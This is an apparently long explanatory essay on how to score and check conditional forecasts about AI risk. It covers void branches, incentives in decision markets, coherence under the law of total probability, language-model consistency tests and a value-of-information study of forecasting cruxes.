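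The method also becomes erratic as conditions get rarer. Suppose a forecaster would get a Brier score of exactly 0.30 on every "if yes" branch, and answers 100 pairs whose conditions are each 2% likely. Each condition that happens counts 50 times and adds 0.15 to the weighted average. If two happen, the estimate is 0.30, which is correct. If four happen, it is 0.60, and there is a 13% chance that none happens and the forecaster appears perfect. If each condition is only 0.1% likely, there is a 90% chance that none happens. If one does, it counts a thousand times and the estimate is 3.0, although the worst possible Brier score is 1. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of questions keeps the estimate within the possible range, but the score for all 100 pairs then depends on the one condition that happened.

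It is also unclear whose P(C) to use. A court has thousands of past decisions from which to estimate how often judges release a given kind of defendant. But the chance that governments will agree to a training pause is itself a contested forecast, and using 1% instead of 2% doubles the weight. Forecasters can't be allowed to supply the figure themselves, because they could shrink the penalty for a bad conditional forecast by claiming that the condition was likely.

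The method fails when the condition's probability is zero, because 1/0 is undefined and there is no outcome to weight. It therefore can't be used for any question about how the past might have gone differently, such as what would have happened if the United States had defaulted in 2023. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. In bail decisions, for example, if every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, nobody of that kind is released, so there is no outcome to give extra weight.

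### When the forecast helps decide the condition

So far the forecaster has had no influence over C. That is a fair assumption for a debt default, but policymakers ask for conditional forecasts because they want help choosing a branch. A forecaster can then affect which of their own forecasts gets scored.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate it with a project manager who must hire one of two developers and opens a conditional market on each. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert arrives who agrees about B but knows A's true chance is 70%.

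If the expert honestly raises A from 60% to 70%, the manager still hires B. The expert earns nothing, because the correction to A is void and they had nothing to add about B. If the expert also pushes B down to 65%, the manager hires A, the slower developer, and pays the expert for improving the forecast for A. Under the Brier score, that improvement is worth 0.1² = 0.01 on average. The expert loses nothing by lying about B, because B's market is void.

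Othman and Sandholm showed that when several experts advise a manager who always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule gives every expert a strict incentive to report honestly. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. The proof considers two experts who disagree only about that option. Both expect the same payment for any given report, because the option they disagree about will never be scored. So no scoring rule can make each expert expect more from reporting their own belief than from reporting the other's.

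Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by that chance. Suppose the manager promises to hire the developer with the better forecast with 90% probability and the other with 10%. An honest expert has a 10% chance of seeing A hired, but the reward for improving A's forecast is then ten times larger, so they still expect 0.01. A lying expert also expects 0.01 for correcting A's forecast, from a 90% chance of a smaller reward. But there is a 10% chance that the manager hires B, and the penalty for the false 65% is then ten times the normal size. On average this penalty is 0.15² = 0.0225, so the lying expert expects to lose 0.0125. An expert therefore expects a better score from honesty, whichever developer has the better forecast.

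To get honest forecasts this way, the manager must hire the developer who looks worse one time in ten. They must also have enough money for the enlarged rewards, which grow without limit as an option's chance approaches zero. To find the smallest chance that a budget allows, Chen and colleagues divide the largest reward that could fall due on an option, before enlargement, by the budget. If that reward is $10 and the manager can afford $1,000, the option needs at least a 1% chance. The favourite can have whatever probability remains after every option has received its minimum.

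A 1% chance of hiring a slower programmer is tolerable. But suppose the choice is whether to release an AI system, and experts think release carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Giving release a 1% chance, just to keep the forecasts honest, would add a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, and nobody should accept that to improve a scoring rule. Setting the chance to zero removes the danger but also removes any reason to forecast truthfully about release. Many conditions in AI risk also can't be chosen at random, such as whether alignment researchers change their minds.

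Even when every option is harmless, the experts have to trust the manager to follow the lottery. Once the forecasts are in, the manager knows who the better developer is and has a strong reason to ignore it. Chen and colleagues admit that the promise to hire the worse one is "simply not credible behavior". If the experts expect the manager to break it, they again have an incentive to lie. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, solved a more practical difficulty by designing a version in which people trade securities instead of submitting probabilities to a scoring rule, with the same expected payoff. The decision-maker must still be committed to following the lottery. A foundation choosing at random between two good research programmes could probably keep such a promise, and the method seems best suited to cases like that.

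The experts discussed so far care only about their score. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, study participants who have a stake in the decision and may distort a forecast to get the outcome they want. An AI company's employees and a campaigner for a training pause would both have such a stake. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that trades on the rejected option have no financial effect, so manipulating them turns out to cost nothing once the option is rejected.

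Public warnings can escape scoring in the same way. A forecaster might believe that the risk of catastrophe without a training pause is 10% but announce 40%. If the chance of no pause is 80% regardless of the announcement, the exaggeration raises their expected squared-error penalty by 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072. If the announcement frightens governments and cuts that chance to 20%, the increase is only 0.018. A more persuasive exaggeration is less likely to be scored. An honest warning that persuades governments to pause training also goes unscored, so a reviewer can't infer dishonesty from an alarming forecast never being tested.

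The mere possibility of manipulation does damage too. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. When the managers only suspected manipulation, they still chose worse policies, even though nobody was manipulating anything. A government that reads conditional forecasts with this suspicion might lose much of their value even if every forecaster is honest. (It would have separate grounds for caution, since Dynomight's objection to reading causes into conditional prices holds with or without manipulation.)

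### How accurate have conditional forecasts been?

Some conditions do come about, and forecasts on those branches can be checked in the ordinary way. Several years of conditional questions have produced surprisingly few results to report.

Metaculus started the Conditional Cup, a tournament for its conditional pairs. As a launch announcement, *Metaculus launches Conditional Cup to explore linked forecasts* promises a new pair every week but gives no results. A search found no accuracy figures for pairs that had since resolved.

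The two combinatorial markets that Laskey, Sun and colleagues describe ran between 2011 and 2015 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The first, DAGGRE, covered world events from October 2011 to May 2013. More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast, but on an average day about 20 users made 80 forecasts on roughly 100 open questions. DAGGRE added conditional trading only in October 2012, so traders could use it for about seven months. A hundred questions can form 9,900 ordered pairs of condition and outcome. Even if traders used only a small fraction of these pairs, most of the pairs they used would have received very little attention.

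SciCast was larger, with more than 10,000 users, around 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day. From November 2014 to March 2015 it offered prizes for accuracy, giving $2,250 in Amazon credit to each of the top 15 participants and $225 to each of the next 135. The 2015 presentation by Laskey, Hanson and colleagues charts SciCast's accuracy and its *calibration*, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To be useful for judging conditional forecasts, a calibration chart would have to separate out the conditional trades whose conditions came true, because a market with good ordinary forecasts could be well calibrated overall and still be poor at conditional ones.

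The experiment in the 2018 paper tests the software. Thirty simulated traders made 240 trades on imaginary sports tournaments, and the researchers measured computing time and memory. The older method took about eight times as long as the newest. These results matter to anyone building such a market, but they don't show whether the prices were right.

*An Experimental Test of Combinatorial Information Markets* uses laboratory experiments to compare the accuracy of combinatorial markets with that of simple markets and of individuals working alone. In the larger of its two set-ups, six people with different information forecast eight yes-or-no variables, which have 256 possible combinations. Subjects in such an experiment work with variables that the experimenters have invented, so they don't have to imagine how governments would respond to an unprecedented event.

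Metaculus is well placed to fill the gap, because the condition in each of its pairs is also a forecasting question. The crowd's probability for that question, from before anyone knew the answer, could serve as the P(C) for weighting. Whoever compiles the table will have to wait until the deadlines have passed, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2027 but can't normally resolve "no" until 2030. An early count would therefore include too many conditions that came true.

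With a new pair every week and a 10% chance that each condition happens, about five of the 52 conditions would happen each year. At that rate, it would take more than eight years to collect the 43 scored branches needed to tell the forecaster who says 60% from the one who says 30%.

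## What can coherence with unconditional forecasts reveal?

Nobody can compare a void forecast with an outcome, but anyone can compare it with the other forecasts the same person gave. The *law of total probability* connects them:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

The unconditional forecast is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by each branch's chance of happening. The concerned forecaster's numbers give 0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25.0%, and the sceptic's give 0.20 × 3.37 + 0.80 × 0.41 = 1.0%, so both sets are coherent. Neither forecaster deserves credit for this, because the "if not" figures were calculated from the same equation.

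Suppose a researcher had asked the concerned forecaster for the missing figure instead of calculating it, and the forecaster had answered 20%. The weighted average of the two branches would then be 0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 20 = 17.24%, well short of 25%. The forecaster would be putting the risk at 25% today while expecting to put it lower whether or not C happens.

### Why incoherence is a fault

De Finetti's answer was that incoherent prices lose the forecaster money. Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets at prices matching these four numbers. A bettor who knows nothing about AI can then make the following trades. The amounts are the bettor's gains in cents, excluding payouts on U.

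| Bettor's trade | If C happens | If C fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the forecaster a $1 ticket on U for 25 cents | +25 | +25 |
| Buy a $1 ticket on U given C for 6.2 cents | −6.2 | refunded |
| Buy a $1 ticket on U given not C for 20 cents | refunded | −20 |
| Sell a ticket that pays 13.8 cents if C happens, for 2.76 cents | −11.04 | +2.76 |
| Total | +7.76 | +7.76 |

If U happens, the bettor owes $1 on the first ticket but collects $1 on whichever conditional ticket is still in force, so the two payments cancel. The forecaster loses 7.76 cents in every case, which is the difference between 25% and 17.24%.

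A forecaster can avoid this by refusing to bet, and few people would want a ticket that pays out after a catastrophe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give another argument, which needs no bets, in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. They consider two events, E and F, where E can't happen without F. Forecasts of 60% for E and 90% for F are coherent, while 95% for E and 55% for F are not. The coherent pair gets the lower total Brier score if both events happen (0.17 against 0.205), if only F happens (0.37 against 1.105) and if neither does (1.17 against 1.205).

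Predd and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set can be beaten in this way. A set of forecasts can be pictured as a point in a cube. Each corner of the cube stands for a combination of outcomes, with 1 for events that happen and 0 for events that don't. The coherent forecasts fill the shape between the corners that could occur. An incoherent forecast lies outside that shape, and moving it to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to all of those corners. The total Brier score is the squared distance to the corner that comes about, so it improves in every case. Other scoring rules need a different measure of distance. Predd and colleagues add up a separate score for each event, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions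 for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the argument for coherence works under much weaker conditions.

The concerned forecaster's incoherent set has a rival of this kind even though one of its conditional forecasts will be void. Compare 25% for U, 6.2% if C and 20% if not with 21.1%, 9.9% and 23.9%, keeping C at 20% in both sets. The second set is coherent. These are the total Brier scores, leaving out the void forecast and the identical forecast of C:

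| What happens | Incoherent set | Coherent rival |
|---|---|---|
| C and U | 1.4423 | 1.4343 |
| C without U | 0.0663 | 0.0543 |
| U without C | 1.2025 | 1.2016 |
| Neither | 0.1025 | 0.1016 |

Incoherence proves that at least one forecast is wrong but not which one, so making the set coherent is guaranteed to reduce only the total squared error, not the error of each forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. These can't both be right, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances were 40% and 30%, this correction makes the first forecast worse, although the total squared error still falls. Similarly, the coherent rival above replaces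 6.2% with 9.9%, which makes the forecast for the unlikely branch worse if 6.2% was the one good number in the set.

### Forecasts of one's own future forecasts

The same law applies over time. If a forecaster will know by 2030 whether C happened, and will then adopt the matching conditional forecast, today's forecast must equal the one they expect, on average, to hold in 2030. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores the consequences in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023).

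Carlsmith points out that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction in which they will change their mind, because only the average change has to be zero. For example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The 1% chance of a fall from 99% to zero balances the likely rise of one point.

Carlsmith applies this to GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely to be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their forecast today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42%. But because the danger feels remote, they may put the chance at only 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart, which lowers the overall forecast to 18%. If they then move to 50% when a scary smart GPT-6 arrives, they have made a mistake that a bettor could exploit. At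 20%, they would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, with the sale taking place only if GPT-6 proves scary smart. Once it does, they think the ticket they are selling is worth $50.

Carlsmith's own forecast had this fault. In a 2021 report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. The catastrophe required the AI, so the two numbers implied a risk of 5/65, or just under 8%, if the AI was built. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be far more worried than that when faced with machines better than people at science and strategy, and he soon more than doubled the 5%. The problem could be found without waiting until 2070 because the two unconditional forecasts implied a conditional one that he did not believe.

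The principle also limits the chance that a forecast will rise by a given factor. If someone at probability p has a chance k of reaching at least x times p, those cases alone contribute at least k × x × p to the average. The average has to be p, so k can't exceed 1/x. A sceptic at 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith cites David Thorstad's figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds it should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. Someone who expects to be impressed by the next generation of AI, and would then say 1%, can't consistently say 0.00002% now.

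A steady rise in worry can still be reasonable. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a passenger on a river boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, the passenger thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger is therefore 80% sure that they will see no sign and become more worried, even though they think they will probably survive.

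For the rise to be predictable, the danger must depend on something likely but not yet certain, and evidence that it has happened must arrive before evidence about how dangerous it is. If the passenger could hear from a mile away whether the waterfall was large, the predictable rise would disappear. Carlsmith thinks some moderate views of AI fit this pattern. Someone may expect AI with human-level general abilities by 2070, believe it carries a small risk of catastrophe, and doubt that good evidence about that risk will come early. They should expect to worry more as the technology approaches and less once it has proved safe. But the passenger's risk rises only from 8% to 10% when the sign fails to appear. If the passenger's estimate jumps to 50%, they have either learned something new about waterfalls or were not using what they already knew.

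All of this assumes that the forecaster trusts their future judgement. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that on the plane they will think a crash much more likely, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Forecasters also shouldn't keep a bad forecast for the sake of consistency. Carlsmith recommends just saying "oops" when the old number was wrong, so a large change of mind may reflect the correction of an earlier mistake. It is a separate, empirical question whether people do move to their stated conditional forecasts when a condition comes about.

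*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the principle into a test for language models. A separate model rates how strongly each answer favours a claim at the start of the reasoning and again later. A regression line then shows how far the starting belief predicts the change. For a rational reasoner, its slope should be zero. A slope of 0.1 means that a model starting at 80% moves six percentage points further upwards, on average, than one starting at 20%, so each drifts further towards the side it started on.

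The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from an internet debating forum. In forecasting, the set-ups with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. The study by He and colleagues examined the models' internal reasoning and gave them no new evidence, so the results concern how models become convinced by their own reasoning more than how they respond to news. A model that never revised its answers would also pass the test, because its slope would be exactly zero.

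### Checking language models' conditional forecasts

Language models make coherence easier to study, because a researcher can put thousands of related questions to a model separately and it won't remember its earlier answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of probability in this way. Three involve conditional questions:

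- *Cond*: the chance of C, times the chance of U given C, must equal the chance that both happen.
- *CondCond*: the same rule for a chain of three events.
- *ExpEvidence*: the law of total probability.

The researchers took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting website, and 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. All had known answers, so the researchers could compare coherence with accuracy. For each rule, they built 500 groups of related questions.

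Separate answers from a language model will never agree exactly, so the researchers used two measures to tell serious violations from noise. The *arbitrage* measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in an automated market. A profit of at least 0.01 counts as a violation, which is roughly what a trader could make from someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The *frequentist* measure compares the forecasts with those of a hypothetical forecaster who estimates each probability by sampling 400 possible futures and counting how often the event happens. A mismatch counts as a violation when it is more than 2.58 standard deviations from what such sampling would produce.

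For the law of total probability, the frequentist measure divides the gap by a standard deviation calculated from all four forecasts. The concerned forecaster's gap of 7.76 points is about 2.9 standard deviations, so it counts as a violation. The tolerance is a bigger problem when the probabilities are low. Suppose the sceptic keeps 1% for U, 20% for C and 0.41% for U if C fails, but gives 10% for U if C happens. These forecasts contradict each other, because a 20% chance of C and a 10% chance of U if C happens already imply at least a 2% chance of U. Yet the sceptic passes, because the gap is only 1.9 standard deviations. The allowance for noise makes sense for a language model, but a reviewer of AI risk forecasts would need a stricter threshold.

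Paleka and colleagues then asked whether more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. They used up to 15 set-ups built on models from 2024, leaving out any that did worse than answering 50% to everything. The table shows the correlation between violations and Brier scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Questions and measure | *Cond* | *CondCond* | *ExpEvidence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website questions, arbitrage | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
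| Website questions, frequentist | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| News questions, arbitrage | 0.71 | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| News questions, frequentist | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The figures for *Cond* are impressive. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. But the correlations are across a small number of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so the figures don't show that a coherent forecast is more likely to be right than an incoherent one from the same model.

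The law of total probability did worst of the three, which weakens the case for using it on conditional pairs. A likely reason is that it is easy to satisfy without thinking. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes this check and several others, though it fails *Cond*, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Some of the conditions may also have had little to do with the outcomes, and a model passes if it gives the same probability with and without the condition. One example in the paper asks whether the space industry's yearly revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026.

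Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model designed for reasoning, broke the law of total probability in 45% to 69% of cases, depending on the questions and the measure, and *Cond* in 41% to 70%. Paleka and colleagues tried to repair a smaller model's forecasts by betting its answers against one another and adopting the resulting probabilities. This made the forecasts more coherent on the rules used for the repair, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other rules.

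Yuan and colleagues had more success in 2026 with GPT-5.1, which they allowed to search the news and tested on 1,587 questions. Moving its answers to the nearest coherent set improved its Brier score by 2.8%. Another method, which used a language model without special training, also removed every violation of the coherence rules but made the score 4.0% worse. Training a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers worked best, improving the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the reasoning to work out why the forecasts disagreed. The rules covered opposites, exhaustive lists of outcomes and events that imply one another, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about conditional forecasts.

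It is also unclear how incoherent current models are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly, and describes the ability as largely mature. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the sum of GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite missed 100% by about 22 points (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight). How researchers ask the questions may explain much of this difference, since a model that sees an event and its opposite together can easily make the two probabilities add up to 100%. There is less evidence on conditional forecasts. Lee and colleagues list coherence checks across several conditions as future work for their simulator.

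### Are coherent people more accurate?

Studies in the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy in human judgement. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) argue that those studies were too small to find one. The studies also let errors in opposite directions cancel out in the coherence score but add up in the accuracy score, which would hide a real connection. More recent research has found correlations between the two, and superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

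Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used the connection to combine people's judgments. In one of their studies, 58 psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 general knowledge topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one or the other. The researchers adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved on a simple average by up to 30% across two sets of data.

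The adjustment works like the geometric argument above. Suppose a student gives Armstrong 70%, Aldrin 20% and "one or the other" 60%. The nearest coherent answers are 60%, 10% and 70%. Each answer moves ten points, so the distance between the two sets is √(3 × 0.1²), or about 0.17. One of the formulas that Collins and colleagues compare, with a moderately strong penalty, would give this student about 18% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a related method to nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting the judges by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than adjusting for coherence alone.

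Collins and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers along with experiments in which 2,858 people combined statistical evidence, including conditional probabilities. They suggest that coherence helps in two ways. In a statistical exercise, following the rules of probability is part of getting the right answer. On a general knowledge question, coherence is only a sign of knowledge, because someone who knows who first walked on the moon will tend to give answers that fit together. A forecast of AI risk seems closer to the second case, where coherence is useful only if the forecaster has relevant knowledge.

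Two of their findings bear on how to collect such forecasts. First, coherence was less useful when the question format made it trivial to achieve. In one of the students' experiments, people saw the four statements on a topic together. In the other, they went through all the other topics before returning to the same one, which made it harder to match their answers deliberately. Second, coherence on one task predicted accuracy on another only to a limited extent, so a forecaster whose election forecasts are perfectly coherent has not shown much about their judgement of AI.

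### How much the law leaves open

The law of total probability is one equation with four unknowns, and the other three forecasts often do little to limit the one that matters. With P(U) at 25% and P(C) at 20%, every possible value of P(U|C) is coherent with some value of P(U|not C):

| Chance of U if C happens | Chance of U if C fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.25% |
| 6.2% | 29.7% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 43.8% | 20.3% |
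| 100% | 6.25% |

The concerned forecaster thinks C would be very good news. A forecaster in the fourth row thinks it would be bad news, and one in the last row thinks it would make catastrophe certain. All three give U a 25% chance and C a 20% chance.

The law does impose a ceiling when U is less likely than C. P(C) × P(U|C) is only part of P(U), so P(U|C) can't exceed P(U)/P(C). This is Carlsmith's limit on growing worry in another form. For a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, the ceiling on P(U|C) is 5% if C is 20% likely. If C is 2% likely, the ceiling is 50%, which rules out very little. The law also imposes a floor when U is very likely. If U has a 90% chance and C a 20% chance, U must have at least a 50% chance given C, because cases without C can account for at most 80 of the 90 percentage points. Few forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe as high as 90%.

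A reviewer might try to do better by working out what P(U|C) should be from the other three forecasts. Rearranging the law gives:

P(U|C) = [P(U) − (1 − P(C)) × P(U|not C)] / P(C)

Any error in P(U|not C) is therefore multiplied by (1 − P(C))/P(C), which is 4 when C is 20% likely and 49 when it is 2% likely. An error in P(U) is multiplied by 1/P(C), which is slightly larger. If the concerned forecaster had put P(U|not C) at 30.7% instead of 29.7%, the implied P(U|C) would drop from 6.2% to 2.2%. With a 2% condition and a 25% overall risk, changing P(U|not C) from 25% to 24.5% raises the implied P(U|C) from 25% to 49.5%. Forecasts in whole percentages aren't precise enough for this calculation.

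The Forecasting Research Institute worked in the other direction, deriving P(U|not C) from P(U) and P(U|C), which is much less sensitive to error. If C has a 20% probability, a four-point error in P(U|C) moves the implied P(U|not C) by only one point. But this also means that P(U|not C) is a poor check on P(U|C), because a forecaster can be very wrong about what would follow from C while the other numbers still look sensible.

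Good forecasts can also fail the check. The law holds for what a person expects on learning that C happened, but it needn't hold for the effects of bringing C about. In the earlier example of a training pause, imposing a pause would make the risk 5.4%, and preventing one would make it 7.2%. A pause has a 16% chance of happening, so the weighted average of the two figures is 6.9%, but the true overall risk in the example is 6.6%. Someone who read "if there is a pause" as "if governments are made to pause" could get every number right and still look incoherent.

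Published summaries cause a similar problem. Suppose three people all think C is 50% likely. One puts the risk at 10% if C happens and 90% if it doesn't, another says 90% and 10%, and the third says 20% for both. Their overall forecasts are 50%, 50% and 20%, so each person is coherent. The median forecast is 20% whether or not C happens, which implies 20% overall, but the median overall forecast is 50%. A reviewer has to check individuals' answers, because a group's medians can be incoherent even when every member is coherent.

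Forecasters who know about the check can also pass it by estimating P(U), P(C) and P(U|not C) carefully and using the formula to calculate P(U|C), without thinking about what the world would be like if C happened. Asking the questions weeks apart, or asking for the chance that C and U both happen, makes it harder to pass by accident, but it won't stop a person who keeps notes or an AI system with a record of its earlier answers. A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one, particularly if the forecaster knew it was coming.

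A forecaster can pass the coherence test honestly and still be wrong about everything. The concerned forecaster and the sceptic both satisfy the law of total probability, and no bettor could exploit either of them. But the concerned forecaster thinks an AI catastrophe is 25 times as likely as the sceptic does, so at least one of them is badly mistaken.

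## What does a question's crux value say about the reasoning behind it?

To learn why the concerned forecaster and the sceptic disagree so widely, a researcher can ask each of them what would change their mind. A forecaster who gives an event, its probability and the forecast they would hold afterwards reveals part of the reasoning behind their overall figure. The *value of information* (VOI) of a question measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about U from its answer. The calculation uses the forecasts for both branches and needs no outcome, so it works even if the condition is never met.

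### How to calculate it

McCaslin and colleagues define VOI through the logarithmic penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened). Once C is settled, the concerned forecaster can keep saying 25% or switch to the matching conditional forecast. VOI is how much they expect switching to reduce their penalty, averaged over the two branches.

| Concerned forecaster | If C happens (20%) | If C fails (80%) |
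|---|---|---|
| New forecast of U | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Expected penalty if they keep saying 25% | 0.356 | 0.614 |
| Expected penalty if they switch | 0.232 | 0.608 |
| Gain from switching | 0.123 | 0.006 |

In the first column, the forecaster thinks U has a 6.2% chance once C happens. If they still said 25%, the penalty would be 1.386 if U happened and 0.288 if it didn't, which averages 0.062 × 1.386 + 0.938 × 0.288 = 0.356. Saying 6.2% lowers the average to 0.232, a gain of about 0.123. If C doesn't happen, the gain from updating is 0.006. Weighting the two gains by the chance of each branch gives a VOI of 0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.006, or about 0.029.

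Each gain in the last row is a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a move from p to q, it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The weighted total is the *mutual information* of C and U.

A VOI of 0.029 means little on its own, so FRI divides it by the VOI of the best possible question, one whose answer would settle U itself. The concerned forecaster now expects a penalty of 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.75 × 0.288 = 0.562, known as the *entropy* of U. Learning whether U happens would reduce that penalty to zero, so the maximum VOI is 0.562, and their crux provides 0.029/0.562, or 5.2% of it. The sceptic is already fairly sure that U won't happen and has much less to learn, with an entropy of only 0.056. The sceptic's crux has a VOI of 0.0053, less than a fifth of the concerned forecaster's, but that is 9.5% of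 the sceptic's maximum. Both percentages are close to the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues found for each participant's single best crux, 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics.

McCaslin and colleagues describe the percentage as the share of the uncertainty about U that a question resolves. This is true only on average. If C fails, the concerned forecaster ends up more uncertain than before, because 29.7% is closer to an even chance than 25% is. (A footnote in their report equates the gain on a single branch with the fall in entropy on that branch, but the two agree only when averaged over both branches.)

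The table also shows that the 20% branch, in which C occurs, contributes about 0.025 of the 0.029 crux value. Both forecasters expect C to fail, which would void the forecast that accounts for most of the question's value.

### Do interviews produce better questions?

FRI's conditional-trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, used VOI to rank questions about AI risk. Staff interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then brainstormed events that would raise that probability and that they considered at least 10% likely. They usually built a path of such events through three successive dates. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

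Question writers turned the results into 75 forecasting questions with exact criteria. An expert's worry about people losing control of their lives to automated systems might become a question called "administrative disempowerment". It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or do one of several similar things.

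Eight sceptical superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. FRI used these quick answers, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well, to choose questions for a slower survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. To check the filter, FRI also included two questions picked at random from the bottom half. The superforecasters gave careful forecasts on 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

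| Question | Source | Mean share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people unintentionally and experts think the world's response has not reduced the danger | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Forecasting site | 0.28% |
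| An AI passes the Turing test set out in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Forecasting site | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but with so few questions and forecasters, that difference could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

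The higher ratings for the interview questions are unsurprising. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody selects those questions for what they reveal about extinction. The superforecasters whose ratings decided the comparison had also helped to choose the finalists. It is useful to know that a deliberate search followed by a filter finds questions that these eight people consider more informative, but the result doesn't show that the interviews were the main reason for the higher ratings.

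The individual scores are much less reliable than the overall comparison. One superforecaster thought administrative disempowerment only 0.5% likely, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5% for the group's average to be 3.55%. If the superforecaster had said 1% instead of 10%, still a tenfold increase, their answer would have scored about 0.9% of the maximum. Leaving out their answer to this question would reduce the advantage of the 2030 interview questions from nine times to roughly six.

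McCaslin and colleagues checked that the answer didn't look like a misplaced decimal point and kept it, arguing that one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is sensible when collecting questions but less helpful when judging the forecast, because the formula gives the same 25% whether the hundredfold increase came from a week of thought or a whim. No two questions differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons.

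The expert survey gave another reason to distrust the rankings. Eleven concerned experts each answered a few of the finalist questions, so only four to six people rated any one question. They ranked administrative disempowerment first among the 2030 questions, as the superforecasters had. But they ranked a question about AI systems buying goods and services on their own second, and it was one of the two that FRI had drawn at random from the bottom half. The 62 interview questions that never reached the slower survey may well have included better cruxes for these experts.

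### Two camps with different cruxes

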